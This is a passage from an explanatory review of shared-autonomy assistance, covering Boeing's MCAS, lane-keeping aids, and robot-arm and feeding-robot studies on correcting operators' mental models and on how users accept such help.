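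MCAS therefore pushed the nose down when the aircraft's attitude was normal. The crew raised the nose again with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS kept lowering it, more than 20 times in all. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, so they had no model of it. In terms of the cart example, MCAS used a wrong estimate of the state, and the pilots' model was missing part of the dynamics.

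The pilots could stop it by switching off the electric trim. Another crew had done this when they faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, and they landed safely. But an override is much less useful when the operator doesn't know what there is to override. To use the switches in time, the pilots had to work out, amid several alarms, that the trim was the problem.

In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading triggered MCAS, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had by then told airlines about MCAS and what to do if it activated wrongly, but knowing this was not enough to save the crew. They switched off the electric trim but couldn't move the tail far enough by hand at the speed they were flying, and MCAS pushed the nose down again after they restored the power.

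MCAS was one of several causes of the Lion Air crash. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that the final report made nine findings and also criticised the training, the maintenance and the coordination between the pilots. But several of Boeing's later changes dealt with how MCAS corrected pilots. The revised version compares two sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column.

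### Why drivers switch off lane-keeping aids

Lane-keeping aids use a camera to track the lines on the road. Some only warn a driver who is drifting out of the lane, while others also steer or brake the car back. They usually do nothing if the driver has signalled, so they treat an unsignalled crossing as a mistake. It often is, but a driver may also cross a line on purpose to pass a cyclist or avoid a pothole. Unlike ESC, the aid has to guess whether the driver meant to cross.

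The most recent observational data come from *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025). The researchers checked the settings of more than 2,000 vehicles from six manufacturers when owners brought them to dealers around Washington, DC, in 2023. They included only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, so if a system was off, someone usually wanted it that way.

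*Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that lane systems were on in 87% of the vehicles surveyed, up from 51% in a similar survey eight years earlier. The rates varied widely between manufacturers, from 21% to 77% in the earlier survey and from 56% to 99% in the later one, according to slides by Wakeman (2025).

Noise seems to explain much of this. According to Kelley Blue Book, drivers in both surveys were more likely to switch off systems that beeped than those that used a light or vibration, and by the second survey more manufacturers had moved away from beeps. Visual speed warnings were on in 70% of vehicles, but only 14% of the vehicles with an audible speed warning had it turned on.

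Lane systems were also on more often when drivers had to go through a settings menu to switch them off than when they could press a button. Some of the 87% may therefore reflect the inconvenience of switching the system off rather than approval of it. The surveys compared different cars and drivers, so they can't show how much each design change contributed.

An aid prevents fewer crashes when drivers switch it off. Suppose a lane system prevents 20% of a certain type of crash when it is on. It would prevent about 10% of those crashes overall if 51% of drivers left it on, and about 17% if 87% did. IIHS suggests this may be one reason lane systems initially improved safety less than automatic emergency braking, which was on in 93% of vehicles in both surveys.

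### How the four aids differ

| Aid | What it assumes about the person | When it acts | Whether the person can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | The driver wants the car to turn as it would with good grip | When the car begins to slide | Some cars have an off switch, but the system comes back on at the next start |
| Envelope protection | The pilot should not go past the limit, or should do so only deliberately | Near a limit | Hard limits: not in normal operation. Soft limits: yes, with extra force |
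| MCAS, as first built | The pilot expects the aircraft to handle like an earlier 737 | When one sensor showed too high an angle of attack, and then repeatedly | Yes, but the crew had to recognise the problem and switch off the electric trim |
| Lane-keeping aids | A driver who crosses a line without signalling has made a mistake | Whenever the car drifts towards a line, perhaps several times in a trip | Yes, by steering against it or switching it off |

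People probably accept an aid more readily if it rarely acts. A driver may go for years without needing stability control or emergency braking, while a lane system can act on a wrong assumption about the same driver every day. The assumption behind stability control is also less likely to be wrong, since hardly anyone wants to skid on an ordinary road. Drivers who have a reason to turn it off, such as getting out of deep sand, can do so if the manufacturer has provided a switch.

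But an operator learns little about an aid that rarely acts. Webb notes that drivers often don't realise that stability control has stepped in. This does little harm while the system works, because the car goes where they steered. It matters more when the system fails, so the US rule requires a warning light that stays on as long as the fault lasts. The Lion Air aircraft should have alerted its crew when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but Boeing had not enabled the alert correctly, and the crew never saw it.

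## Should the machine correct the operator's belief instead?

Correcting the operator's belief is attractive wherever people will use a device for a long time, because an operator who has learned how the device responds can manage without the assistant. Correcting commands helps only while the assistant is working. But learning takes time, and there is less evidence for correcting beliefs. New displays and altered video have helped people in small experiments, which didn't measure whether anyone came to understand the device better. Nobody appears to have compared correcting the operator's belief with dynamics transfer on the same task.

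It also matters which belief is wrong. Besides mistaking the machine's state or its dynamics, an operator under shared autonomy can misunderstand the assistant.

### Showing what the machine is about to do

A robot arm sometimes has to move away from an object before reaching for it, because one of the arm's joints has reached its limit. An operator who doesn't know this may conclude that the assistant has picked the wrong object, and resist its help. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, tried to prevent this with augmented reality, which draws computer graphics over the wearer's view of the room.

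Twenty-seven people wore a headset and used a game controller to make a robot grasp four objects on a table, first alone and then with policy blending, with the assistant's share set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99 in turn. One group saw nothing about the assistant's plans. Another saw a sphere around the object the assistant predicted was the goal, and a third saw the sphere and ghostly copies of the gripper along the planned path.

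| What people saw | Share of the movement with no command from the person | Predictability (1 to 5) | Usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 2.22 | 63.1 |
| Goal | 38.8% | 2.26 | 64.7 |
| Goal and path | 58.2% | 3.15 | 77.0 |

People who saw both the goal and the path left more of the movement to the assistant than the first group did, and found the robot more predictable. Both differences were statistically significant. The sphere marking the goal changed almost nothing on its own, and the differences in usability could easily be due to chance. No group saw the path without the sphere, so the sphere may have been unnecessary.

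People who saw the path may have let go of the controls because they had checked it and found it good, or because the robot looked competent. To find out which, experimenters would have to make the assistant sometimes display a plan for the wrong object and measure how quickly people took over. The graphics also showed only the assistant's plan, so they couldn't correct a wrong belief about how the arm responds to the controller.

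A similar display could do that for the cart, with a marker on the track showing where the cart will be in one second if the stick stays where it is. An operator travelling at 2 m/s on a clear stretch centres the stick and expects the marker to jump back to the cart, but it stays 2 metres ahead. Pulling the stick fully back moves the marker to 1.5 metres ahead. The operator can discover both facts well before reaching the mark.

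A display can also be very simple. In an earlier drone experiment by Backman and colleagues, pilots sometimes struggled to tell what the assistant was doing or what it needed from them. *From Novice to Skilled* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2023) added red and green lights and tested them in a new study with 29 people. The software trained with simulated pilots to learn when to use the lights to indicate likely success or prompt the pilot to act. When pilots had to photograph a platform from above, the lights cut the time by 19.5% and the flight length by 17.9%. Pilots preferred the lights to the other conditions, which included an augmented-reality display.

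In the same study, the assistant's changes to the commands made a much larger difference, raising the success rate from 54% to 96% for photographs and from 17% to 96% for landings. A red light also gives the pilot no reason for the warning, so it may improve a flight without improving the pilot's internal model.

### Changing what the operator sees

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, left people's habits alone and altered the picture so that those habits would work. Their software estimates the real state, predicts what the operator would conclude from each picture it could show, and chooses

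o = argmin_o′ D_KL( b(s) ‖ b_H(s | o′) )

where b is the software's estimate of the state s, and b_H is the belief the operator would form after seeing the picture o′. Dynamics transfer uses the same divergence to choose a command. Here the software carries out every command as given, and it doesn't need to know the operator's goal while it is helping.

Suppose an operator judges a spacecraft's tilt to be 80% of what the indicator shows. When the craft tilts by 10 degrees, the software shows 12.5, which the operator judges to be 10. To learn such a distortion, the software uses past attempts at known tasks to find the misperception that would make the operator's commands sensible. This applies the approach of inverse soft Q-learning to beliefs about the state.

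Twelve people tried the method on four tasks. The task most like teleoperation was a driving game whose video alternated between a quarter of a second live and a quarter of a second frozen. People could tell that the picture had frozen, but they kept steering as if it were current. The software predicted the car's present position from the last live picture and the driver's recent steering, and displayed that instead. With this display, drivers scored significantly higher (p < 0.001) and reported feeling more in control. In simulation, longer delays made the predictions worse, and scores fell both with and without help.

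In another task, people navigated a small grid using messages about objects in front of them, but their map left out some of the objects. The software inferred from their moves that messages about the missing objects were useless to them, and it mentioned landmarks on their map instead. They reached the goal faster (p < 0.01). The software had to combine data from several people because one person's moves were too noisy to learn from.

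In the lander experiment with the exaggerated tilt indicator, Reddy and colleagues fit a separate distortion to each player. Tilt fell (p < 0.05), but everyone flew without help first, so practice may explain some of the reduction. They answer that performance stayed fairly flat during the unassisted attempts and improved sharply when the assistance began. They also acknowledge that they couldn't measure what real players believed. They could measure the beliefs of a simulated person finding their way through a house. That person's estimate of their own position became more accurate, and their success rate rose from 73% to 100%.

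Changing the display can correct beliefs about the state, but the cart's operator is wrong about the dynamics, and no display can make the cart brake when the stick is centred. A changed display could still fix the worst failure of dynamics transfer, which is that the assistant starts braking only when the operator lets go. At speed v, the cart needs v²/2 metres to stop, so suppose the screen shows the cart that far ahead of its real position. At 2 m/s, the image reaches the mark when the real cart is still 2 metres short. The operator then lets go, the assistant brakes fully, and the cart stops on the mark.

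On the screen, the cart appears to stop instantly, as the operator expected. While the real cart brakes, it moves forward as fast as the v²/2 metres between it and the image shrink, so the image stays still. This combination works in theory, but *Assisted Perception* doesn't test it. It is also dangerous, because if someone steps onto the track between the real cart and its image, the cart on the screen seems to be past them already. The display also gives the operator stronger evidence for the false belief that the cart stops instantly.

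### Explaining and teaching

The most direct way to correct a belief is to tell the operator what is wrong with it. In model reconciliation, a robot compares its own model with its estimate of the person's and explains the difference. Most versions assume that the robot has a complete model of the person, which is unrealistic for someone using an assistive arm at home. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by starting from the person's question.

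If the user of a wheelchair-mounted arm asks why it can't pour from a flask into a mug, a language model first checks whether the robot has any general knowledge of the objects. It then checks whether the action is available, whether the robot has located those objects in the room, and whether any required condition is unmet. In this case, the robot's internal state may indicate that it isn't holding the flask, and the language model gives that as the reason.

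The user can then disagree. If the robot says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software changes the robot's model. This is sensible because the robot's model may be the wrong one. Besch and colleagues let users overwrite only facts about the current scene. Letting an operator overwrite the model of the cart's dynamics without a check would be dangerous, because an operator who insists that the cart stops when the stick is centred would be replacing the right model with the wrong one. A short test drive would settle such a dispute more reliably than either party's belief.

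Besch and colleagues ran 40 recorded situations through the software three times each. It explained missing objects correctly every time and missing conditions 79% of the time. The second figure rose to 92% when they gave the language model a dictionary of the robot's more unusual labels. One label was a cabinet's Ikea product name, which the model had interpreted as an Ikea bag. The researchers didn't test whether users understood the explanations or controlled the arm better afterwards.

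People can also improve without feeling that they understand more. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it examples. One group received feedback on whether the robot had learned what they meant to teach, and averaged 10.5 out of 13. A second received feedback on whether it had learned anything, and averaged 9.5. A third received no feedback and averaged 8.9. The first group clearly beat the third, but its lead over the second was barely significant on a one-sided test and would not have been significant on a two-sided one.

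All three groups tended to disagree that they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, and the first group gave the lowest average rating. Their teaching may have improved because the feedback stopped rewarding accidental successes. An operator could similarly learn to stop the cart at the mark without being able to explain why the method works, which might be enough until the task changes.

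A robot can also teach the operator through its movements. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that people update their internal model of a new robot by acting and watching the result. A robot that can predict these updates can choose its movements partly for what the operator will learn from them.

We could describe the operator's belief as the share of its speed that the cart keeps after the stick returns to the centre. The operator starts with a belief of 0, but the true value is 1. If watching the cart coast closes 30% of the remaining gap each time, the belief rises to 0.30 after one viewing, 0.66 after three and 0.83 after five. An assistant that always brakes for the operator leaves the belief at 0. An assistant that plans for the operator to learn would let the cart coast slowly along an empty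 stretch, where overshooting does no harm, and would still brake near a wall.

The 30% is the weak point of such a plan because people learn at different rates. In Stavropoulos and colleagues' steering experiment, people hardly updated their beliefs when they couldn't see the ground moving. An operator with a poor video link might learn very little from watching the cart coast, even after many times.

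Software can also teach operators before the job starts. *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans* (Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues, 2022) describes software that splits a task, such as parking a simulated car with a joystick, into shorter skills and builds drills from them. Practising the skills improved people's performance by about 40% compared with practising the whole manoeuvre, and drills suited to the individual added up to 25% more. This is the strongest evidence here that software can make people better at controlling a device, though the study measured skill rather than belief.

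### Does help get in the way of learning?

Assistance can remove the mistakes the operator would have learned from. When dynamics transfer works well, the cart stops soon after the stick returns to the centre, so everything the operator sees supports the false belief. The belief does no harm until the assistant fails or the operator has to drive a cart without one.

Psychologists noticed a similar problem in how people learn movements. According to the guidance hypothesis, frequent guidance improves performance during practice but can worsen it later, because learners come to depend on the guidance. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed this in 1984 for feedback about results, and in 1994 Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite reported support for it with physical guidance of the arm. Learning to move an arm differs from learning how a machine responds, but in both cases the learner needs to experience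 the error to correct it.

Rehabilitation robots face this question directly because they are meant to help patients move by themselves. In *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn that too much help may suppress a person's own effort, while too little may leave the task unfinished. They cite a 2022 study by Özen, Buetler and Marchal-Crespo, which found that people learned a dynamic task less well when a robot supported the weight of their arm, and better when they could feel the simulated forces. The second result is a reason to let operators feel how a machine really responds, at least during training.

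Assist-as-needed control supplies only the effort that the person can't. In Li and colleagues' version, the robot's help is the smallest amount that satisfies

help ≥ required torque − κ × the person's estimated capability

where torque is turning force and κ is the fraction of their capability that the robot counts on. Suppose a movement needs 10 newton-metres at the elbow and the robot estimates that the person can produce 12. With κ at 0.5, the value in the experiments, the robot supplies 10 − 6 = 4.

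A robot using this method has to decide why an arm has left the expected path. If the person is aiming somewhere else, the robot should change the path, but if they are too weak to follow it, the robot should help more. Li and colleagues use two signals to tell these apart. A persistent push against the robot suggests a new aim, and a mismatch between muscle activity and the resulting torque suggests a change in capability. The share of the credit that goes to a new aim moves towards

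(E_aim + 0.5E₀) / (E_aim + E_capability + E₀)

where the first two E terms measure the evidence for each explanation and E₀ is a small constant that keeps weak evidence from deciding the matter. If the evidence is 0.3 for a new aim and 0.1 for a change in capability, and E₀ is 0.1, the share is 0.35 / 0.5 = 70%.

Nine healthy people wore the robot and reached for targets at three heights, with and without weights on the wrist. The robot had no information about the target height. The credit for a new aim averaged 0.49 for the usual target without a weight. It fell to about 0.4 when the experimenters added a weight and rose to about 0.6 when they changed the target instead, so it moved in the right direction for both causes.

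The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The arm deviated from the robot's intended path by an average of 1.0 degree with this method, 2.3 degrees with a version that estimated both causes but didn't divide the credit, and 7.3 degrees with an older method. The difference between the first two wasn't significant. The two newer methods also move the path towards where the person seems to be going, which reduces the measured gap even if the help is no better. Li and colleagues didn't test patients or learning, so the study doesn't show whether their method avoids the harm of constant guidance.

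This method leaves out a third explanation, that the operator falsely believes braking is unnecessary. An assist-as-needed method for the cart would have to account for that belief. It could then let the operator overshoot the mark and learn from it, stepping in only when the cart was about to run out of room to stop before a wall.

### When the operator learns and the assistant doesn't

Suppose the cart's operator has learned from a lesson that the stick sets acceleration. The cart is moving at 0.5 m/s. The operator pulls the stick halfway back, which commands an acceleration of −0.5 m/s² and would stop the cart in one second.

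The assistant still works from the old belief that the stick sets speed and that halfway back means reversing at 0.5 m/s. To reach that speed, it brakes at the maximum of 1 m/s². After one second the cart is going backwards at 0.5 m/s.

The operator now pushes the stick halfway forward to stop the cart, which is again correct. The assistant treats this as a wish to go forward at 0.5 m/s and accelerates fully, and a second later the cart is back at its original speed. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. Centring the stick would stop the cart, but the operator has just learned not to do that. An operator who had skipped the lesson would have centred the stick and stopped.

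Real operators would probably notice that something was wrong. Aronson and Short found in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024) that people deliberately change how they give commands when software helps them. In their first experiment, 24 people moved a very fast ball around a screen to pop bubbles. They played once with direct control, once with the computer's commands averaged with theirs, and once with the computer steering the ball and using their key presses only to infer which bubble they wanted.

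Scores rose with each increase in assistance. With averaging, 11 people said they aimed for clusters of bubbles, and several left the fine movements to the computer. When the computer did all the steering, 10 described pressing keys more or less at random. The recorded key presses matched these accounts, since people changed direction less as assistance increased. An assistant that treats every key press as an attempt to reach a particular bubble would misread someone who has stopped aiming.

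The second experiment used a real robot arm and "assistance" that worked against people. Thirty passers-by tried to pick up one of two cups of sweets while the software pulled the arm towards three arbitrary points around the cups. People succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts. Some found positions where the opposing pulls balanced, and hovered there before lowering the arm. Others began by moving the joystick to see how the arm responded, which a goal-inference method would wrongly treat as evidence of a goal.

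Aronson and Short argue that people could not have succeeded without adapting to the software. The success rate alone doesn't prove this, because someone who kept steering towards the cup by eye might also have overcome the software's pull, which had only half the control. The participants' descriptions of their strategies and their small improvement with practice are better evidence. Both tasks were simple enough to learn in minutes, and people may not adapt as well to a complicated assistant.

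An assistant can allow for learning by tracking more than one possible belief. In the earlier example, an operator at the mark centres the stick with probability 0.88 under the old belief and pulls it back with probability 0.88 under the correct one. If the assistant starts with a 5% probability that the operator has learned, one pull raises it to 28%, a second on another approach to 74%, and a third to 95%. But if the assistant assumes that beliefs never change, old evidence accumulates, as it did in Aronson and Short's analysis of goal inference, and gradually giving that evidence less weight would help here too.

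Other assistants learn from the operator's recent behaviour without modelling the operator's beliefs. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) retrains its assistant between uses, so that the assistant can copy how a person has opened the fridge before. A separate network checks whether the current commands resemble earlier ones, and if they don't, the assistant returns control to the person. This would help the newly trained cart operator, whose half-pull looks unfamiliar, so it would reach the cart unchanged. With a beginner, though, the assistant might learn to copy mistakes. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (2024) also refines its assistance after each use while keeping what it learned earlier, mainly to cope with changes such as new obstacles.

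The robot can also try to change the person's strategy while it adapts to them. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that uses a model of how people adapt to guide them towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against their own preference. In the paper's experiment with people, this improved performance compared with a robot that always followed the person's preference, and people still trusted the robot. The result doesn't show that the robot corrected anyone's belief, because someone can go along with a better strategy without learning why it is better.

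Even an assistant that tracks changes can misread an operator who has adapted to it. Suppose the operator understands the cart perfectly and has noticed that, with the assistant on, centring the stick stops the cart. The operator therefore sensibly centres it. The assistant receives the same command as before and infers that the operator still holds the old belief. More driving with the assistant on won't reveal whether the operator still holds that belief, but a few seconds of direct control on a clear stretch of track would, as long as the operator knows that the assistant is off.

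## When do users welcome correction, and when does it frustrate them?

Users tend to welcome correction when the task is hard and the software has correctly inferred what they want. They dislike it when the software is wrong, and their opinions differ when they could have managed alone. Help often leaves people feeling less in control, but that doesn't always make them dislike it. The experiments behind these findings had between 8 and 24 participants each, many of them students or people with a background in robotics, and most took place in a single visit. None was designed to study operators with a wrong internal model, so the findings apply to that case only indirectly.

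### Hard tasks and wrong guesses

In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students steer a robot by moving their own arms, which a sensor tracked. The students had to grasp the farther of two objects, and policy blending mixed their movements with the robot's. In the timid version, the robot's share grew with its confidence, but it never took full control. In the aggressive version, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. In half of the tasks, the researchers deliberately made the robot wrong at first by having it head for whichever object was closer.

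| Task | Robot heads for the right object | Robot heads for the wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Similar times, preferences split | Timid help faster and preferred |
| Hard | Aggressive help faster and preferred by everyone | Timid help faster and preferred |

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. They took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot was wrong than when it was right, and hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones. Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower than timid help overall, but only because the robot was wrong so often. If the robot had been right nine times out of ten, aggressive help could easily have been faster.

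Differences in time accounted for only about 44% of the variation in people's preferences (a correlation of 0.66). Some students strongly preferred the timid robot on hard tasks where it was wrong, even though it saved them less time than it saved others. On easy tasks where the robot was right, some chose timid help although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

After watching the robot go for the wrong object, students said they didn't trust the aggressive version, and they couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that task difficulty also explains why one earlier study found aggressive help better while another found that people preferred manual control. The explanation is plausible, but with eight people the combined effect of difficulty, correctness and aggressiveness was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

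Operators with a wrong internal model find the task hard, which favours strong help, but their commands also make the assistant's estimate of their goal less accurate, so strong help is more likely to be wrong. They are also poor judges of whether the help is wrong. Someone who expects the cart to stop instantly will see correct early braking as an error, and could lose trust in the assistant as a result.

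### Faster, but less in control

Hindsight optimization, which starts helping before the user's goal is certain, got a mixed response from its first users. In 2015, Javdani and colleagues compared it with blending by having ten people with robotics experience pick up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. The participants were faster with hindsight optimization, and noticed this, but felt significantly less in control (p = 0.007). Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), which leans towards blending but, with so few people, is not statistically distinguishable from no preference.

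One participant said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." Another complained of movements they hadn't expected or planned. In the recordings, some people who liked the new method let the arm do most of the moving and pushed the joystick only to steer it towards the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the arm. One of them still finished sooner with the new method than with blending, which suggests that the method helped even while the person resisted it. Another participant disliked the method at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved.

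The preference reversed in the later feeding experiment. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people from the local community, aged 19 to 59, and analysed 22 of them. Each person tried to position a fork over a chosen bite of food five times with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy. People felt less in control with each successive method, and every difference was significant. Yet they liked hindsight optimization more than blending (p = 0.012) and ranked it higher (p = 0.006). They also succeeded more often with it than with blending or direct control.

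The feeding task was harder because a two-axis joystick had to control six kinds of movement through three modes. With hindsight optimization, 8 of the 22 users never had to switch modes. Blending started helping late, and one user remarked that "most of the hard work was done by me." So people willingly gave up some control when they got useful help in return, but were annoyed by help that came only once they could easily do the rest themselves.

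Full autonomy was the fastest method, but users on average ranked it below direct control, although the difference was not significant. It chose the bite itself, and one user complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted." Users may therefore have objected to losing the choice of bite as much as to losing control of the arm. Hindsight optimization also caused problems when the camera located a bite slightly wrongly, because the arm kept returning the fork to the wrong place while the user tried to adjust it.

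People also rarely blamed themselves. Nineteen users failed at least once under direct control, but only two commented on their own performance. Others said that the system "seemed off for some reason" or "did not do what I intended." Of the eight who saw full autonomy fail, five criticised the algorithm. Users volunteered these comments, so they are not a measurement, but they fit how a wrong internal model would feel. When a cart rolls past the mark, its operator thinks the cart misbehaved, so an offer to correct their driving may seem to address the wrong problem.

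### People who depend on the robot

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) describes a study of ten people with spinal cord injuries. Unlike most participants in the studies discussed so far, most of these people could not grasp any of the test objects, of which there were six, unaided. The study randomly assigned them to two groups. One group moved and turned a robot's gripper with separate commands. The other clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm fetched it. Each person had one session of one to two hours a week for three weeks.

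Afterwards, participants rated the robot's effect on their competence, adaptability and self-esteem from −3 to +3. The average was 2.19 in the manual group and 2.00 in the automatic group. The paper reports no significance test for this gap, and the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem (1.90 against 1.70). Each person used only one mode, so we can't tell from these scores which one people would choose. The safer conclusion is that automation made the work easier without making people more satisfied.

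In the automatic group, needing more clicks was strongly associated with lower satisfaction (a correlation of −0.90), while in the manual group the correlation was −0.30 and not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate a decline in their own performance better than a decline in the machine's. That matches the voluntary comments from the feeding study. However, in groups this small, one or two people can produce a strong correlation.

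The manual users also got satisfaction from improving. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, report that by the end of the three weeks both modes took about the same time because the manual users had improved markedly, though manual control still took more effort. Several participants had confused yaw, which turns the gripper left or right, with roll, which twists it, so they took longer and used extra commands. They may have misunderstood what the controls did or which way the gripper was facing. Either way, the manual group was satisfied with the device even though some members partly misunderstood it, so operators with a wrong internal model won't necessarily ask for correction.

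People may want different things from the robot depending on how much they can do unaided. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested a robot that feeds people with a fork. Ten people with limited mobility, aged 28 to 57, used a version in which they chose how the robot speared the food, how it presented the bite and when it approached. They compared it with versions that each automated one of those decisions. The researchers also staged errors, from which the robot recovered on its second try.

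Ratings did not differ significantly between the levels of autonomy, but the six participants with the greatest limitations gave significantly higher scores on the questions about autonomy than the other four (p < 0.03). One of the six wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except the speed. A participant with more movement suggested that the robot should work by itself but ask for instructions after a failure.

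On average, participants said they could accept errors in picking up food about 30% of the time and errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. No one noticed a staged error in which the robot waited five seconds too long before approaching. This tolerance makes sense when the alternative is worse. One participant, who already had a robot arm with no automation, estimated that eating one piece of fruit with it would take 45 minutes, while a trial in the study took a minute and a half. But even the least automated version in the study planned and carried out the movements itself, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared ways of dividing decisions between user and robot, and did not test whether people wanted to steer the arm themselves.

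Longer use outside a laboratory could change these opinions, but few studies have examined it. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), five people with motor impairments and one community researcher used the robot to eat meals in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. One community researcher then used it to eat 10 meals at home over five days. When problems arose that the designers had not planned for, people recovered by changing how much the robot did by itself. This supports letting users adjust the robot's help, though one home is too few to show how most people would adjust it.

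### Letting people set the amount of help

If people wanted only speed and low effort, they would choose the assistance that gave them the most of both. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, 4 of whom had spinal cord injuries, choose how much help they received. Participants asked for "more" or "a little less" help, and an experimenter adjusted three settings: the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it stopped growing, and the maximum share of control the assistant could take.

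A single request for "more" help could make a large difference. Suppose help starts at a confidence of 0.2 and grows until 0.6, where the assistant has 70% of the control. At a confidence of 0.4, halfway between, its share is 35%. Asking for "more" lowers both thresholds by 0.1 and raises the maximum to 80%, so the share at the same confidence rises to 0.8 × 0.3/0.4 = 60%. People took about ten minutes on average to settle on a setting.

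Everyone tried the strongest preset before choosing a setting. In 7 of the 34 rounds of adjustment, people settled on a setting that was clearly slower than that preset, and in 14 they settled on one that needed more mode switches, so they were evidently not just minimising time or effort. Between the first task and the second, the injured participants asked for more help, while the uninjured ones asked for less even though they then performed worse. With only four injured participants, this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the feeding robot result, where people who found unaided control more taxing wanted more assistance.

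A dial lets people change how much help they get during a task. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) gave a dial to 24 people who used a joystick and a robot arm to grasp a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The dial set the assistant's share of control from 0 to 1 and started each attempt at 0.5. Over 192 attempts, people stayed at or near 0.5 in 54%, chose nearly full assistance in 20% and chose no assistance in 5%. In two thirds of the attempts, they never touched the dial after the attempt began.

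The popularity of 0.5 is hard to interpret because it was also the default. Collier and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that users found it too much work to attend to a dial while steering. Similarly, drivers leave lane-keeping aids on more often when they have to go through a menu to switch them off. Leaving a setting unchanged is therefore weak evidence that users approve of it.

### Fighting the robot

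Some frustration comes from software that undoes what the person has just done. Kalliokoski and others built a telepresence robot, which carries a camera so that a distant user can look around. The robot drove itself but let the user push it off its path, then returned to its own route when the user stopped pushing. Participants described "fighting against the robot."

Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, changed the robot's route planning so that an operator's correction lasted. When the operator moves the joystick halfway to the left, the robot plans a new route that favours a strip 2.5 metres to the left while still avoiding obstacles. The researchers compared this with switching between manual and automatic driving in two virtual-reality experiments with a one-second delay. Twenty people completed each experiment. They had to keep the robot away from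 toxic pools that it couldn't detect, and in the second experiment they also had to identify animals.

Shared control and switching had nearly equal results. Average workload on a standard scale was 48.5 with shared control and 50.9 with switching in the first experiment, and 50.6 and 50.3 in the second. Feelings of control did not differ significantly either. Switching was preferred by 11 of 20 people in the first experiment and 10 of 20 in the second. For most measures, the results were about three to five times as likely if the methods were equal as if they differed, which suggests a real absence of difference rather than a lack of data.

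People who chose switching said it was simpler and gave them more control. Those who chose shared control said it took less effort, especially with the delay. A questionnaire about whether people generally feel in charge of their lives did not predict their choice. The studies excluded 12 people who couldn't finish both tasks without removing the headset, so they may understate how unpleasant either method can be. In these studies, the person knew about the pools and the robot needed correcting, which is the reverse of an AI correcting an operator.

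A robot can also let the person feel its intentions. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, made a robot arm respond more sluggishly when the person steered away from where the robot thought they were going. While the robot is still unsure of the goal, the resistance is proportional to

d = d₁ − d₂ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the person's direction and the robot's, d₁ is the base level of resistance, and d₂ grows with the robot's confidence. The experiment used d₁ = 2. When confidence is half the level at which the robot counts as sure, d₂ is 1. Steering with the robot then meets a resistance of 1, steering at right angles meets 2, and steering directly against it meets 3. Once the robot is sure, it pulls in its intended direction as well.

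Twelve people, nine with a background in robotics, used the arm to grasp stationery with no help, with ordinary blending, and with blending plus this guidance. They either kept one goal throughout a trial or switched goals, once or repeatedly, when they heard a sound. Blending made them faster than no help, but it didn't reduce the disagreement between their commands and the robot's. When they switched goals repeatedly, disagreement was higher with blending than with no help. With the added guidance, people were faster still and disagreement fell, and ten of the twelve preferred it.

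Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to better communication, but their study design can't separate that from the effect of stronger help, because the guidance also pulled the arm and steered it clear of awkward joint positions. Disagreement can fall because people understand the robot or because they give in to it. A fair test would show people the same information without the pull, and would include trials in which the robot was wrong with high confidence. Resistance would at least warn the cart's operator that something was wrong before the cart reached the mark, but the operator couldn't tell from it whether the assistant had the wrong goal or they had misunderstood the stick.

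### Sense of agency

In psychology, the sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling what happens. According to the comparator model, a leading explanation, people predict the result of each action and compare it with what they then perceive. The action feels like their own when the two match, and less so when they differ noticeably.

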